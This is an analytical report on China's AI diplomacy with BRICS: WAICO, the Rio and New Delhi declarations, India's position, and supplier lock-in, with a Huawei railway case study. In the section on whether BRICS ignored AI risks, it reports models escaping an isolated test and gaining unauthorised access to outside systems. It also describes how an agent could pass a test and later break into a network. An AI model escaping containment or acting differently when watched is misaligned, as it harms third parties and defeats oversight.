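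The published record consists almost entirely of attendance figures, which aren't enough to settle the argument. For example, the Chinese commerce ministry's training academy reported in 2023 that it had taught nearly 59,000 people from developing countries since 1998, but did not report what the training had achieved. A fair test would compare officials who attended with similar applicants who did not get a place, and check a year or two later whether the attendees had started more AI projects, written better tenders or bought more from the companies they visited. South Africa's government could begin without China's help by asking returning officials what they had changed at work and which suppliers had called them since.

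## How does China want AI to be governed, and how far did BRICS agree?

Besides models and training, China has offered developing countries a larger say in the international rules for AI. Chinese officials have described the rules they want in a series of documents since 2023, and in July 2026 they founded an organisation, WAICO, to work on them. BRICS leaders accepted many of the same ideas in their Rio statement of 2025. They added little in New Delhi and probably did not mention WAICO.

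### China's position in its own documents

Xi announced the Global AI Governance Initiative on 18 October 2023, a day after the US government tightened its controls on selling advanced chips to China. Several of its principles respond to American policy. Under these principles, governments should not form exclusive groups to hold back other countries' AI, or break up the supply chain with one-sided restrictions. All countries should also have equal rights to develop and use AI, whatever their size, strength or "social system", a diplomatic way of saying that a one-party state has the same standing as a democracy.

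State sovereignty underlies most of the other principles. Under the initiative, companies that supply AI abroad should obey the laws of the countries they sell to, and nobody should use AI to manipulate public opinion or interfere in another country's affairs. Each government would decide what its citizens may do with AI. The initiative also calls for AI to stay under human control, for tests matched to the level of risk, and for talks within the United Nations on an international institution to govern AI.

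China released the Global AI Governance Action Plan in Shanghai on 26 July 2025, three days after the Trump administration published a plan for American dominance in AI. The Chinese plan has thirteen points and is more practical than the initiative. It covers data centres, electricity, shared datasets, open-source communities and technical standards, and it treats the UN as the main channel for negotiations. One point is devoted to safety and proposes risk assessments, a system for testing AI, and exchanges of information about threats. The plan proposes no limit on how capable AI systems may become.

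Xi repeated these themes in his speech at the Shanghai conference in July 2026. He compared AI development to a symphony that no country should turn into a solo, according to *Why China's AI vision is winning the Global South* (2026), an opinion article on a Chinese state website. China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026) reported that he also promised better laws, standards and ethical guidelines to keep AI "safe, reliable and controllable".

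China has qualified its support for open-source AI since 2023, when its initiative simply called for making AI technology available to the public on open-source terms. The conference's closing document, *Chair's Statement of the 2026 World AI Conference and High-Level Meeting* (Beijing Review, 2026), supports open-source communities "in a responsible manner" and respects "the independent choices of enterprises". Alibaba or Moonshot could therefore keep a model private without departing from Chinese policy. The caution is probably deliberate, since officials were discussing curbs on foreign access to the best Chinese models that same summer.

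### What human control means in China

In practice, human control in China mostly means that the state supervises AI services before and after their public release. A company that wants to offer a chatbot in mainland China must assess its security and register it with the Cyberspace Administration, the internet regulator. More than 600 services had completed this process by late 2025.

A technical standard from 2024 describes the assessment and lists 31 risks, including discrimination, breaches of privacy and content that violates "core socialist values". The company draws at least 300 questions at random from a bank of questions that its model should refuse, and the model must refuse at least 95 percent of those drawn. A second test uses questions that the model should answer, including some about China's political system and history, and the model may refuse no more than 5 percent of them.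 The second test stops companies from passing the first by making their chatbots avoid politics altogether.

Chinese officials also use the phrase as it is used in Western debates about AI safety. In a framework revised in September 2025, the national cybersecurity standards committee lists the danger that people could lose control of advanced AI, and advises developers to keep final decisions with humans. But the framework is guidance, and companies do not need a licence to train a more powerful model. In November 2024, Xi agreed with President Biden that humans should keep control over any decision to use nuclear weapons.

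Critics object that "human" control in China is control by the Communist Party. The same filter that stops a chatbot from explaining how to make a bomb also stops it from discussing the killings around Tiananmen Square in 1989. Chinese citizens can't ask an independent court to overturn the regulator's decisions, and the police use AI to watch them. Supporters can fairly reply that China had binding rules for chatbots before most democracies did, and that its regulator can take a dangerous product off the market. But the registration test mainly checks a model's answers, so it would do much less to catch an AI agent that gave acceptable answers during the test and later broke into a computer network.

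Under the principle of sovereignty, other governments can accept the phrase without copying China's system. South Africa's constitution protects free expression, so a South African regulator would have to define harmful content far more narrowly than China does. A government that already censors its press could adopt China's definition almost unchanged.

### WAICO: what is known and what is missing

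China proposed WAICO on 26 July 2025, according to CGTN (2026), and Foreign Minister Wang Yi signed its founding agreement in Shanghai less than a year later, which is very fast for a treaty organisation. *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, describes WAICO as an independent intergovernmental organisation that follows the purposes of the UN Charter. Its stated aim is to promote cooperation and "global governance" so that AI develops in a beneficial, safe and fair direction.

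The clearest list of WAICO's tasks comes from the RCC, a post-Soviet association of communications authorities. The RCC's *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026) lists three main functions: harmonising technical standards, making different systems work together, and supporting open-source development. None of these involves licensing models, inspecting laboratories or punishing companies. On this description, WAICO is a forum and a standards body, and China Economic Review's headline overstates its powers by calling it an "AI governing body".

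Standards could still give WAICO influence. World Trade Organization rules require members to base their technical regulations on international standards where suitable ones exist. If WAICO's standards qualified as international standards, a country that wrote different rules for medical AI, for example, might have to justify them to its trading partners. WAICO's standards would probably qualify only if it let every WTO member take part in writing them.

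The ministry did not describe WAICO's organs, voting rules or budget. *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation*, published by SESEC, a European project that tracks Chinese standards, reported after the July signings that WAICO was still settling its leadership and governance. These details will determine how much say developing countries get. If each member has one vote, the African members together could easily outvote China. If votes follow contributions, China could end up with a veto, as it has at the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank, which it also founded. China has about 26 percent of the votes there, and the biggest decisions need 75 percent. Consensus would give every member a veto, including China.

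WAICO's independence from China depends as much on funding as on votes, and would be limited if China paid most of the budget. Membership fees would help, but the poorest members could not pay much.

### How it fits with the UN

WAICO is outside the UN system. The UN set up two AI bodies of its own in August 2025, neither of which can make binding rules. One is a scientific panel of 40 experts. The other is the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a regular meeting of governments, with the first planned for Geneva in July 2026.

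UN Secretary-General António Guterres attended the signing ceremony. The next day, he called WAICO a "natural development" of Xi's 2023 initiative and said every nation needed a seat at the table, according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). His presence gave WAICO some legitimacy but did not make it a UN agency or place it under the General Assembly.

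In the statement that BRICS leaders signed in Rio on 6 July 2025, China agreed that governments must avoid duplication in AI governance "at all costs". Twenty days later it proposed WAICO, which raises the awkward question of why the world needed another body. The two positions are compatible if WAICO keeps to training, open-source software and technical work, for which the UN bodies have little money, but they are much harder to reconcile if it starts to negotiate general principles, which is the purpose of the Global Dialogue.

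China has a practical argument for setting up a separate organisation. At India's AI summit in February 2026, Michael Kratsios, the head of the American delegation, said that the United States totally rejected global governance of AI. A UN body with real powers was therefore unlikely to win American support, whereas a separate organisation needs support only from the countries that want to join.

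### How many members, and which BRICS countries?

On 16 July 2026, 29 countries signed the agreement to establish a global AI co-operation body. They included Russia, Belarus, Serbia, Cuba, Brazil and Venezuela, along with ten African and twelve Asian states, according to AsiaOne's *29 countries sign agreement to establish global AI co-operation body* (2026). Eight more countries signed on 30 and 31 July. Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026) lists them as Brunei, Dominica, Georgia, Iran, Sudan, Tanzania, Togo and Vietnam. This brings the total to 37, which matches SESEC's figures.

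Some accounts list 39 members. Two more governments may have signed after July, but traceable signatures account for only 37. A signature does not always bind a country. Brazil's Congress normally has to approve a treaty, and so does South Africa's Parliament unless the agreement is purely technical or administrative.

Seven of the eleven BRICS members have signed. China, Russia, Brazil, Indonesia, Ethiopia and South Africa were founders, and Iran followed on 31 July. At least five of the ten partner countries have also signed: Belarus, Cuba, Kazakhstan, Uzbekistan and Vietnam.

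India, Egypt, Saudi Arabia and the UAE do not appear to have joined. This is least certain for Egypt and the two Gulf states, because the Chinese foreign ministry named only five of the foreign signatories in July. But in September Xi was still inviting BRICS countries to take part, which suggests that some were not yet members. India's absence matters most because it has the largest population in the group and was writing the first draft of the summit declaration.

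### From Rio to New Delhi

The Rio statement is the most detailed text on AI that BRICS leaders have agreed, and it matches most of the points in China's 2023 initiative. The leaders put the UN at the centre of AI governance, affirmed every country's right to write its own rules, and said all countries were entitled to develop and use AI. They asked for better access to "critical components", which in practice means chips. They also encouraged open-source development and wanted humans to keep "ultimate authority and oversight".

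Other parts of the statement go beyond what China usually asks for or are harder to reconcile with Chinese practice. The leaders wanted independent audits to check for bias, transparency about models' inputs and outputs, and payment for people whose copyrighted work AI companies use. They said technical standards should not become a barrier to smaller companies and poorer countries. They also limited the statement to civilian uses, although Xi had asked major powers in his initiative to be prudent about military AI.

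The main New Delhi Declaration has a much shorter passage on AI. webindia123, which gives the fullest account, reports that the leaders wanted more international cooperation to widen access to AI resources, promote trustworthy technology, support science and reduce risks. They also mentioned economic growth, social good and the energy efficiency of AI systems. These subjects closely match the pillars of the declaration from India's AI summit in February, such as "democratising AI resources" and AI for "economic development and social good". India led the drafting, and the passage reads more like Indian policy than Chinese.

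Most of what BRICS agreed on AI was ready long before Xi arrived. When BRICS foreign ministers met in May, India's text as chair already linked AI to growth and called for more accessible AI resources, according to The Mainstream's *BRICS outlines major digital strategy focused on AI, cybersecurity and connectivity*. The text also welcomed India's summit and included a promise to carry out the Rio statement (NDTV, 2026).

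The table compares the main clauses. The New Delhi column follows webindia123's account, except for the general line on the UN, which comes from El Ciudadano's *BRICS New Delhi Declaration 2026* (2026).

| Subject | Rio statement, July 2025 | New Delhi Declaration, September 2026 | China's position |
|---|---|---|---|
| United Nations | Centre of AI governance; no duplicate bodies | Central role in world affairs generally; promise to implement the Rio statement | UN as main channel, with WAICO beside it |
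| Access | Right to develop and use AI; access to chips and finance | Wider access to AI resources | Equal rights; no technology blocs |
| Open source | Encouraged, in line with national policies | None reported | A BRICS open-source community |
| Human control | Ultimate human authority and oversight | "Human-centred" use in education | AI always under human control |
| Advanced AI | "Prudent approach" to human-level systems | General call to reduce risks | AI that is safe and controllable |
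| Industry | AI for farming, energy, transport and other sectors | Exchanges on "new industrialisation" | AI for new industrialisation |
| Forums | UN scientific panel and Global Dialogue | India's summit and the Shanghai conference | WAICO and the Shanghai conference |

The BRICS leaders softened their position most clearly by shifting from governance to cooperation. In Rio, they called for global governance that would reduce risks and serve all countries, even in their main declaration, TASS reported in *Global AI governance must address needs of all nations*. In New Delhi, they called for cooperation on access, trust, science and risk. They promised to implement the Rio statement, so they did not withdraw their earlier position, but they added no new rules.

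China got some of its language into the text. The leaders acknowledged the Shanghai conference and its contribution to AI "for good and for all", which is almost exactly the wording of the conference's closing statement. They also noted an existing BRICS centre that helps manufacturers adopt digital technology and hosts exchanges on "new industrialisation", the phrase in Xi's proposal. But they qualified this by referring to each member's national priorities, and gave the centre no new money or duties. They mentioned India more warmly, congratulating it on its February summit.

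Webindia123's account covers AI in fields as varied as power grids and copyright, but doesn't mention WAICO or the BRICS open-source community. *BRICS leaders adopt joint declaration at summit in New Delhi* (Zhang, 2026), a report by China's state news agency, devotes one sentence to AI and mentions neither. BRICS leaders probably didn't endorse either one, since a Chinese state journalist would have had good reason to report an endorsement.

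The declaration omits the open-source community because Xi proposed it the day after the leaders adopted the text. Timing does not explain why the declaration also omits WAICO, which was two months old by then and included seven BRICS members. Under the consensus rule, India or another country outside WAICO could have kept it out by objecting. It is also possible that China did not press for a mention, since Xi could use his speech to invite the other BRICS members to join without anyone's approval.

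The remaining AI clauses are spread across the declaration and are mostly modest. The leaders welcomed a discussion paper on AI and the green economy and supported sharing experience on AI in finance. They wanted their patent and copyright offices to work together and rights holders to be paid fairly when companies use protected work to train AI. The declaration also repeats, nearly word for word, the Rio statement's warning about models that misrepresent cultures missing from their training data. Diplomats from countries like South Africa can now cite two BRICS texts when they ask developers to cover African languages properly.

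### India between Washington and Beijing

India's government agrees with China that a few countries and companies have too much control over AI, but it does not want China to lead the response. Indian officials used the AI Impact Summit in February to propose a path between the United States and China, according to Hindustan Times' *Xi's open-source AI pitch* (2026). The summit's declaration (AI Impact Summit, 2026) opens with a Sanskrit phrase about the welfare and happiness of all, and argues that AI fulfils its promise only when humanity shares the benefits. CADE notes that the declaration groups its voluntary principles under seven pillars, or "chakras". The United States and China both endorsed it, which they probably would not have done if it had contained binding duties.

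The Fudan University study of BRICS and AI cites the summit as evidence of a "development-first path", which would put India close to China. The study is right about both governments' priorities but leaves out India's choice of partners. During the February summit, India also joined Pax Silica, an American-led group that aims to secure supply chains for chips and AI. China opposes such groups as technology blocs. India thus wants access to American chips while remaining free to use models from anywhere.

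Prime Minister Narendra Modi has made fairly specific requests. In Rio he welcomed the BRICS leaders' statement and asked for global standards to verify where digital content comes from, as LatestLY reported. In New Delhi he warned against using technology and minerals as weapons. The United States and China could both take that as criticism, since Washington restricts chips and Beijing had restricted the rare earths that Indian carmakers need.

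India distrusts Chinese technology mainly for security reasons. Twenty Indian soldiers died in a border clash with Chinese troops in June 2020. Within weeks the government banned TikTok and 58 other Chinese apps, and it later left Huawei and ZTE out of its 5G trials. In January 2025 the finance ministry told staff not to use AI tools such as ChatGPT and DeepSeek on office devices, because they could expose confidential data. Yet the government was willing to use Chinese models as long as the data stayed in India. The same week, the technology minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, said India would host DeepSeek's models on Indian servers.

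By that test, India could accept models from Xi's open-source community, but would be much less likely to accept his digital cloud platform if it stored members' data on Chinese-run servers.

Indian commentators disagreed over the offer. Deng (2026) summarised several of them in *China, India share objective interests in AI co-op*, an article in China's state-run Global Times. The Indian Express said a BRICS scheme could run alongside India's own programme, which pays for computing power and Indian-made models. The Times of India raised concerns about security and dependence. Sagar Vishnoi, who runs an Indian technology policy group, warned before the summit that replacing Western suppliers with others would not amount to sovereignty. An editorial in The Hindu, summarised in BRICS Information Sharing & Exchanging Platform's *AI Cooperation*, was more favourable. It argued that open-source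 projects could make countries less dependent on unpredictable American policy and help them defend against AI-enabled attacks at low cost.

Chinese analysts replied that India has good programmers and a huge market but weaker infrastructure and manufacturing. Xiang Ligang, the head of a Beijing industry alliance, told the Global Times that Indian developers could build on open models and adapt them to local needs, and suggested starting with healthcare and manufacturing. Indian developers can already use open models this way without a BRICS agreement.

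Hu Zhiyong, who directs a centre for Indian studies in Zhejiang, was less hopeful. He expected political mistrust and the gap in technical ability to make it hard to turn goodwill into projects. Hu's forecast fits the record better than Xiang's. China and India had been repairing relations since late 2024, and Xi and Modi met during the summit, but India still did not join WAICO, which was the easiest step available.

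### Did BRICS ignore the dangers?

Mithun MK (2026) made a different complaint, that the leaders discussed how to spread AI while its developers were asking to slow down. The column, *BRICS missed the AI labs slow down warning. India should not*, appeared in the Indian newspaper The Pioneer two days after the declaration. Anthropic's Dario Amodei had called for slower gains in capability so that safety work could catch up, and Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had supported him.

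Mithun MK relied more on recent incidents than on predictions of human extinction. In July, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from a test that was supposed to be isolated and got into the systems of the model-sharing site Hugging Face. Anthropic then reviewed 141,006 of its own test runs and found three cases in which its models had gained unauthorised access to real organisations. Even such a low rate matters, because companies run enormous numbers of these tests and one successful break-in can do a lot of damage.

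The column slightly overstates the silence. The New Delhi Declaration calls for reducing risks, and the Rio statement has a section on artificial general intelligence, meaning AI as capable as people across most tasks. The leaders asked for a "prudent approach" to it, but their stated worry was that a few actors might control such a system and make other countries dependent. They also wanted the research to help speed up economic growth. Neither text sets a level of capability at which developers should stop and run more tests. The closest proposal in New Delhi was Ramaphosa's call for independent evaluation.

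Chinese commentators argue that countries with little AI need access to the technology before restrictions on it. China Daily's *BRICS pivotal in formulating AI rules* (2026) presents closing the development gap as one of the group's main tasks. The opinion article on the Chinese state website compares AI with nuclear technology, arguing that the powers that already had nuclear technology used safety and non-proliferation as pretexts to keep others out.

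The comparison should appeal to Indians, whose governments have always refused to sign the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty because it lets five countries keep their weapons. But it leaves out that the treaty promised members peaceful nuclear technology in exchange for giving up the bomb, and that far fewer countries have nuclear weapons today than experts feared in the 1960s. A similar bargain for AI would combine limits on the most dangerous systems with help for everyone else.

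Widening access to AI and slowing its development mostly concern different models. No serious proposal for a slowdown would affect the small models that a clinic can run on a laptop. The two goals conflict only over the most capable models. If Chinese companies joined a pause, the free models that developing countries download would improve more slowly, but if they did not, American companies would have little reason to pause.

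Mithun MK accepts that a pause could preserve the lead of American and Chinese companies, so wants India to combine it with public computing power and local-language systems. The column proposes a temporary agreement with a fixed review date, outside evaluators working within the leading companies, and agreed thresholds that would trigger more tests or a halt. China is the only BRICS member whose companies train models near the frontier, so such a pact would depend far more on Beijing and Washington than on the rest of the group. The other members could still ask for one. In Rio the leaders said they were open to revising their AI guidelines, and they will next meet in China.

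## What does China gain, and do its partners become dependent?

Chinese companies publish the weights of their models for free, and the Chinese government pays for many of its AI courses, presumably because both expect something in return. CKGSB Knowledge's *China's AI push to the Global South* (November 2026) treats Xi's proposed BRICS open-source community as another step in Beijing's effort to make China a leading force in developing and governing AI. Its publisher, the Cheung Kong Graduate School of Business, is a private Chinese business school, so China's rivals are not alone in this reading. Xi gave a similar reason in 2018, when he told the Politburo that leadership in AI would have a "lead goose effect". The Wire China's *Surrounding American AI from the South* explains that the goose at the head of a flock decides where the others fly.

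Analysts at three foreign institutes reached similar conclusions in 2026. IDSA, the Indian defence institute, divides China's AI diplomacy into three parts: spreading open-weight models, building networks for technology and training, and founding institutions such as WAICO. Chatham House, in London, argued in August that the institutions depend on the models, because Beijing's ideas about governance would attract little interest without good Chinese AI behind them. *AI cooperation under the shadow of China's Digital Silk Road* (Thibaut, 2026) covers the networks, data centres and loans that AI services rely on. Thibaut works for the Digital Forensic Research Lab at the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank. The Digital Silk Road is the digital part of China's Belt and Road programme. All three institutes are in countries whose governments distrust Chinese technology, so their agreement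 is weaker evidence than it seems.

### Markets, standards, data and votes

An open-weight model earns its developer little directly. The money comes from products customers buy to use with it, such as cloud services, phones and network equipment. Thibaut points out that Chinese technology firms can make more than the home market will buy, and that China's high-tech exports rose from about $360 billion in 2009 to $856 billion in 2024. Africa is still a small part of this business. Huawei, China's largest maker of telecoms equipment, earned about $5.8 billion there in 2019, less than 5 percent of its worldwide revenue. But the company needs new customers in developing countries because the United States, Britain and others have shut it out of their 5G networks.

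Semafor's *Token diplomacy* describes a Chinese strategy of supplying AI tokens instead of ports, railways and telecoms networks. Tokens have a commercial advantage over a port because customers pay for them every month they use the service, but customers can also stop buying them much more easily.

IDSA also expects Chinese companies to gain from technical standards. If a railway bases its tender on a Chinese specification, Chinese suppliers already meet it, while European suppliers have to redesign their products. Thibaut counts 108 standards agreements between China and 65 national, regional and international bodies. Thibaut writes in one passage that such agreements make finance for railways and other large projects conditional on using Chinese standards, but in another describes the same 108 as ordinary cooperation agreements with standards bodies. The second description is probably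 right for most of them, because standards bodies do not lend money.

Both IDSA and Thibaut think China will gain data from developing countries. Chatbots and cloud services run by Chinese companies could plausibly provide it, but a model that a country downloads and runs on its own machines sends nothing back to its developer. Chinese-built buildings and networks may be a bigger risk. In 2018 Le Monde reported that computers in the African Union's headquarters, which China had built and equipped, had sent data to Shanghai every night for five years. Chinese and African Union officials denied it, and the Union signed a new agreement with Huawei the following year.

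Huawei (2026) now promises South African public bodies that their data will stay in the country, along with end-to-end security and work for local partners. Local storage helps a department comply with data protection law, but a contract would have to specify separately who can log in to the servers.

China also hopes for diplomatic support. Thibaut cites a study by Damian Raess, Wanlin Ren and Patrick Wagner that found that countries receiving more Chinese state finance on commercial terms voted more like China in the UN General Assembly, especially if they were democracies. The study covers such lending in general rather than AI projects. The cause could also run the other way, since another study Thibaut cites found that Latin American governments that disagreed with Washington at the UN were more likely to borrow from China. The General Assembly's adoption of China's AI resolution in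 July 2024 is weak evidence that China bought votes, because every member accepted it, including the United States.

Ninsiima (2026), in *How China-Africa Relations Are Shaping the Geopolitics of AI*, includes critical minerals among China's gains. Demand for AI infrastructure raises demand for these minerals, and China is already Africa's largest bilateral creditor. This gain doesn't depend on African countries using Chinese AI.

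Analysts disagree about how much of this Beijing plans. IDSA writes that the spread of Chinese models is "cultivating strategic dependencies". Thibaut describes a looser arrangement in which companies pursue their own business abroad and sometimes relabel it. For example, Tencent and Alibaba presented investments they had already planned in Southeast Asia as Digital Silk Road projects to win political support. Thibaut's account fits the September offers better, because China named no host for the open-source community, and a government with a detailed plan probably would have.

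They also expect different obstacles. Chatham House worries that the Chinese government will restrict downloads, making the models less appealing. IDSA thinks China's influence will depend on whether other governments accept its standards. Thibaut lists debt, exports of surveillance technology, and systems poorly suited to local conditions.

### Lock-in, layer by layer

Lock-in occurs when switching suppliers is so expensive that the customer stays. Thibaut argues that each purchase of Chinese technology makes switching more expensive. A government with a Chinese network finds it convenient to add a Chinese cloud service, then Chinese AI on that cloud.

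Suppose South Africa's health ministry buys an AI assistant that looks up treatment guidelines for nurses and drafts referral letters. It buys the whole system from one Chinese supplier and pays with a Chinese loan. A few years later, the ministry wants to change suppliers.

| Layer | What the ministry bought | What it could keep | Cost of replacing it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Qwen, adapted with local data | Test questions and training examples | Low |
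| Cloud | Servers, storage and a database | Patient records, if it can export them | Moderate to high |
| Chips | Huawei Ascend | The model's weights and most common software | Low if rented, high if bought |
| Network | Routers and radio equipment | Buildings, masts and most cables | Very high, but seldom necessary |
| Finance | A Chinese state loan | Nothing, as the debt remains | High |
| Staff | Engineers trained on the supplier's tools | General skills | Moderate |

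The ministry could replace Qwen within weeks. Common programs for running models accept requests in the same format for any model, so the engineers would mostly change settings and rewrite instructions. The small correction they had trained for Qwen would not work with Google's Gemma, because its tables of numbers are sized to match Qwen's. Training a new one from the same examples would be inexpensive. Nurses would then have to check the new model's answers. At five minutes each, 1,000 answers would take one nurse about two working weeks.

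Two well-known projects have already changed models, one towards Chinese technology and one away from it. Singapore's national AI programme built its Southeast Asian language model on Meta's Llama, then moved to Alibaba's Qwen in late 2025, according to *The Real Export in China's AI Boom Is the Foundation* (China Economic Net, 2026), an opinion article in a Chinese state outlet. In Uganda, the charity Sunbird AI built its Sunflower models on Qwen but used Gemma for newer work. Munga (2026), in *China and the United States Are Running Different AI Races in Africa*, explains that the smaller Gemma models cost about the same to train, need less computing power to run and can work on phones. They can also learn speech, which helps people who can't read. A national ministry can afford to change models if a charity in Kampala can.

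Changing the cloud provider would take longer. Moving 50 terabytes of records would cost only $5,000 at ten US cents a gigabyte, but moving the software would be more expensive. If the ministry's engineers had used the supplier's own database, login system and monitoring tools, they would have to rewrite everything that depended on them, which could take a team many months. They could have avoided much of this work by choosing a free database that runs on any cloud.

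Customers are tempted to start with a Chinese cloud partly because it is cheaper. Thibaut reports that Chinese providers in Southeast Asia commonly charge 20 to 40 percent less than American ones. State credit lowers their costs, and intense competition in China has accustomed them to charging low prices. A customer that can't switch providers has no protection if the discount ends.

However, some of Thibaut's figures exaggerate how little choice buyers have. Thibaut credits Chinese companies with the entire cloud market in Malaysia, Thailand and the Philippines, and almost all of it in Argentina, Mexico and Peru. These figures were out of date when the analysis appeared in February 2026, because Amazon had opened groups of data centres in Malaysia in August 2024 and in Thailand and Mexico in January 2025. South Africa has all three big American providers.

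Renting Huawei's Ascend chips would make the ministry less dependent on them than buying them, because it could end the contract and run the same weights on Nvidia hardware. If it had bought the chips, it would lose most of what it had paid when it switched. Any software its engineers had written for Huawei's chips would also need rewriting. Ascend chips also carry a legal risk, because the US Commerce Department warned in May 2025 that using the most advanced ones could break American export rules, even outside the United States.

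Networks are the hardest layer to replace. By 2021, Huawei had built about half of Africa's 3G networks and around 70 percent of its 4G networks, according to Thibaut. The best guide to the cost of removing such equipment is the United States, where Congress required small telephone companies to remove Huawei and ZTE hardware. The American regulator estimated the cost at about $5 billion, mostly for companies with few customers. But the equipment locks in the network's owner far more than its users. The health ministry could change its AI supplier without changing the network, because a Huawei router carries requests to an American model just as well.

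The government would still owe the loan even if nurses had stopped using the assistant it paid for. Chinese state lenders often require the borrower to spend much of the money in China. Tanzania used Chinese finance for its national broadband network, and Thibaut reports that the purchasing followed Chinese rules, local firms got mostly low-value work, and limited training left gaps in the country's ability to run the network. Thibaut also cites research by AidData, an American group that tracks Chinese lending, on loans that require countries to pay their commodity earnings into accounts the lenders control. In low-income commodity exporters, these accounts hold on average the equivalent of more than 20 percent of a year's payments on foreign public debt.

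South Africa is less exposed to this kind of pressure because its government borrows mostly at home and in rand. Its state companies are more exposed. The China Development Bank lent the power company Eskom $2.5 billion in 2018.

A ministry can become dependent on a supplier through its staff, which is easy to overlook because the contract doesn't list them as equipment. An engineer who has learned one company's control panels can learn another's in a few weeks or months, but a ministry with only two or three such engineers can't spare them while they retrain. The supplier's technicians may then run the system, leaving the ministry with nobody able to judge a competing bid.

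### Huawei on South Africa's railways

The Passenger Rail Agency of South Africa (PRASA) has bought several of these layers from Huawei. *Be Moved*, an article on Huawei's website by Ngonyama, PRASA's chief information officer, dates the relationship to 2013, when Huawei supplied a radio system for trains. PRASA's digital plan then moved from broadband to cloud services and AI. PRASA now has an assistant, running DeepSeek on Huawei Cloud, that answers maintenance engineers' questions, and it is building a data hub for operations such as train dispatching, ticketing and security.

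Its best-known Huawei system guards against thieves, who had stolen so much cable and equipment from the railway that some services stopped. An optical fibre along the boundary detects vibrations, and one unit can cover up to 20 kilometres. When the fibre detects one, cameras check the spot and software classifies the cause as a person or something harmless, such as an animal or heavy rain, before an alarm reaches the control room.

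Chinese media say that security incidents along the railway fell by 80 percent after PRASA installed the system. The earliest traceable source for the figure is Xinhua Silk Road's *South Africa's railways steadily chug into the AI era* (2025), published on 1 August with photographs supplied by Huawei. The article gives no incident counts, no dates for the comparison and no source. A year earlier, Huawei's *Safeguarding South Africa's vital rail system* (2024) reported no results, and PRASA's chief executive, Hishaam Emeran, was still looking forward to the system being "fully operational".

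Later articles have repeated the figure without adding evidence. In July 2026 People's Daily attributed it only to unnamed "statistics", although the same article cites PRASA's annual report for passenger numbers. The article also describes the theft of cables and rails as a growing problem on South Africa's railways. The columnist Noor, repeating the claim, turned the fall in security incidents into a fall in crime and described Braamfontein, where PRASA runs a control centre and repairs passenger trains, as the country's main freight artery.

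The system also covers very little of the railway. Railway Gazette reports that Huawei installed it at six depots, while PRASA has 498 stations and thousands of kilometres of track. Incidents may well have fallen by 80 percent at a depot with a new fence sensor and guards who respond to it. A fall of that size across the network would need another explanation, such as more guards or the return of regular trains to idle lines that thieves had stripped. PRASA could settle the question by publishing monthly incident counts for the six depots and similar depots without the system.

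Xinhua Silk Road also gives no source for its report that the maintenance assistant finds information over 90 percent faster and saves each employee an average of 1.5 hours a day. The often-quoted 30 percent cut in operating costs is only a forecast. Chinese state media make similar claims about other countries. *China's AI solutions power development, improve safety across Global South* (2026), a Xinhua report, credits Chinese drones and sensors with more than tripling Cambodian shrimp farmers' income per hectare, but gives no comparison with farmers who did not use them.

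PRASA's purchases fit Thibaut's pattern of one layer leading to the next, since Huawei went from supplying a train radio to supplying an AI assistant in about 12 years. But PRASA is only partly locked in. It could replace DeepSeek fairly easily, and the radio follows an international railway standard that European companies also use. Its new trains come from a consortium led by the French manufacturer Alstom. The data hub would be the hardest part to replace, because staff across the railway will build their daily work around it.

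Huawei is extending its railway business from South Africa to the rest of the region. It helped South Africa's state freight company, Transnet, build a backbone network (TechAfrica News, 2022). In October 2026 Huawei and the Southern African Railways Association launched a joint initiative to digitise the region's railways (Gibson, 2026). If several countries write joint specifications with Huawei's help, the company will have an advantage in their later tenders. The association could reduce that advantage by asking other suppliers to comment before it adopts any specification.

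### Do buyers become dependent?

In IDSA's Southeast Asian examples, governments bought Chinese equipment but drew on EU and UN rules. Using a Chinese network therefore does not commit a government to Chinese policy, but the examples do not show that these governments could replace the network.

Governments also spread their purchases deliberately. Lee (2026), writing for the Hudson Institute, a conservative American think tank, found that most Southeast Asian states consider it too risky to align firmly with either the United States or China. The finding is persuasive because the institute generally wants Asian countries to move closer to Washington. Dhanani (2026), in *Beyond the U.S.-China Binary*, adds that India and the Gulf states now offer technology too. Buyers can also bargain. To sell cloud services in Saudi Arabia, Alibaba licensed its technology to a joint company that is 55 percent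 owned and operated by Saudi Telecom.

However, few governments appear to be hedging in public. By July 2026 the United States had gathered 35 countries behind its AI Opportunity Statement, and 29 had signed up to WAICO. Kazakhstan was the only one on both lists, a source familiar with the American position told Chen, Hall and Baptista of Reuters. But signing a statement is easy, and a government can hedge just as well through what it buys. Brazil and Indonesia, for example, joined WAICO but have large American data centres.

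Downloaded weights are a buyer's strongest protection, but they do not guarantee access to improved versions. DigiChina's *Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference* finds it unclear whether the Chinese officials considering limits on foreign access fear dangerous AI or the loss of Chinese know-how. Limits meant to protect know-how would worry foreign users more, because they would apply to every good model rather than only the dangerous ones.

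Convenience can also keep developers using Chinese models. Munga reports that people have made more than 150,000 adapted versions of Qwen on Hugging Face, compared with 83,000 for Google's models. Many are probably abandoned experiments, but a programmer with a problem will find more guides and ready-made tools for Qwen than for its competitors. Munga still thinks African developers are "choosing what China offers" rather than China itself, and would switch for a better American product. The switch from Qwen to Gemma in Uganda supports this.

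Dependence has done the most harm in South Africa when it involved physical equipment. Transnet, which runs the country's freight railway, bought hundreds of locomotives from the Chinese state company CRRC in deals that investigators later found to be corrupt. The South African government had good reason to start the resulting dispute over contracts and tax, but during it CRRC stopped supplying spare parts that Transnet couldn't buy elsewhere. Well over a hundred locomotives stood idle while mines waited for trains.

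An AI system that controls trains or a power grid could put a ministry in the same position if only the supplier can repair it. A ministry wouldn't depend in this way on the supplier of a chatbot for nurses, because it can replace the chatbot and the nurses can work without it in the meantime. The risk of dependence therefore comes more from how closely the supplier has tied the AI to equipment the buyer can't do without than from whether the AI is Chinese.

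### The competing American offer

The US government wants to sell American AI to the same countries. Its AI Action Plan of July 2025 calls for exporting the "full stack", from chips and data centres to models and applications. Ratna's *India, AI and America's new 'Global South' strategy* describes the export programme as working with Pax Silica, the American-led group on chip supply that India joined in February. It also reports that Microsoft has promised to invest about $50 billion in AI infrastructure across the Global South by 2030.

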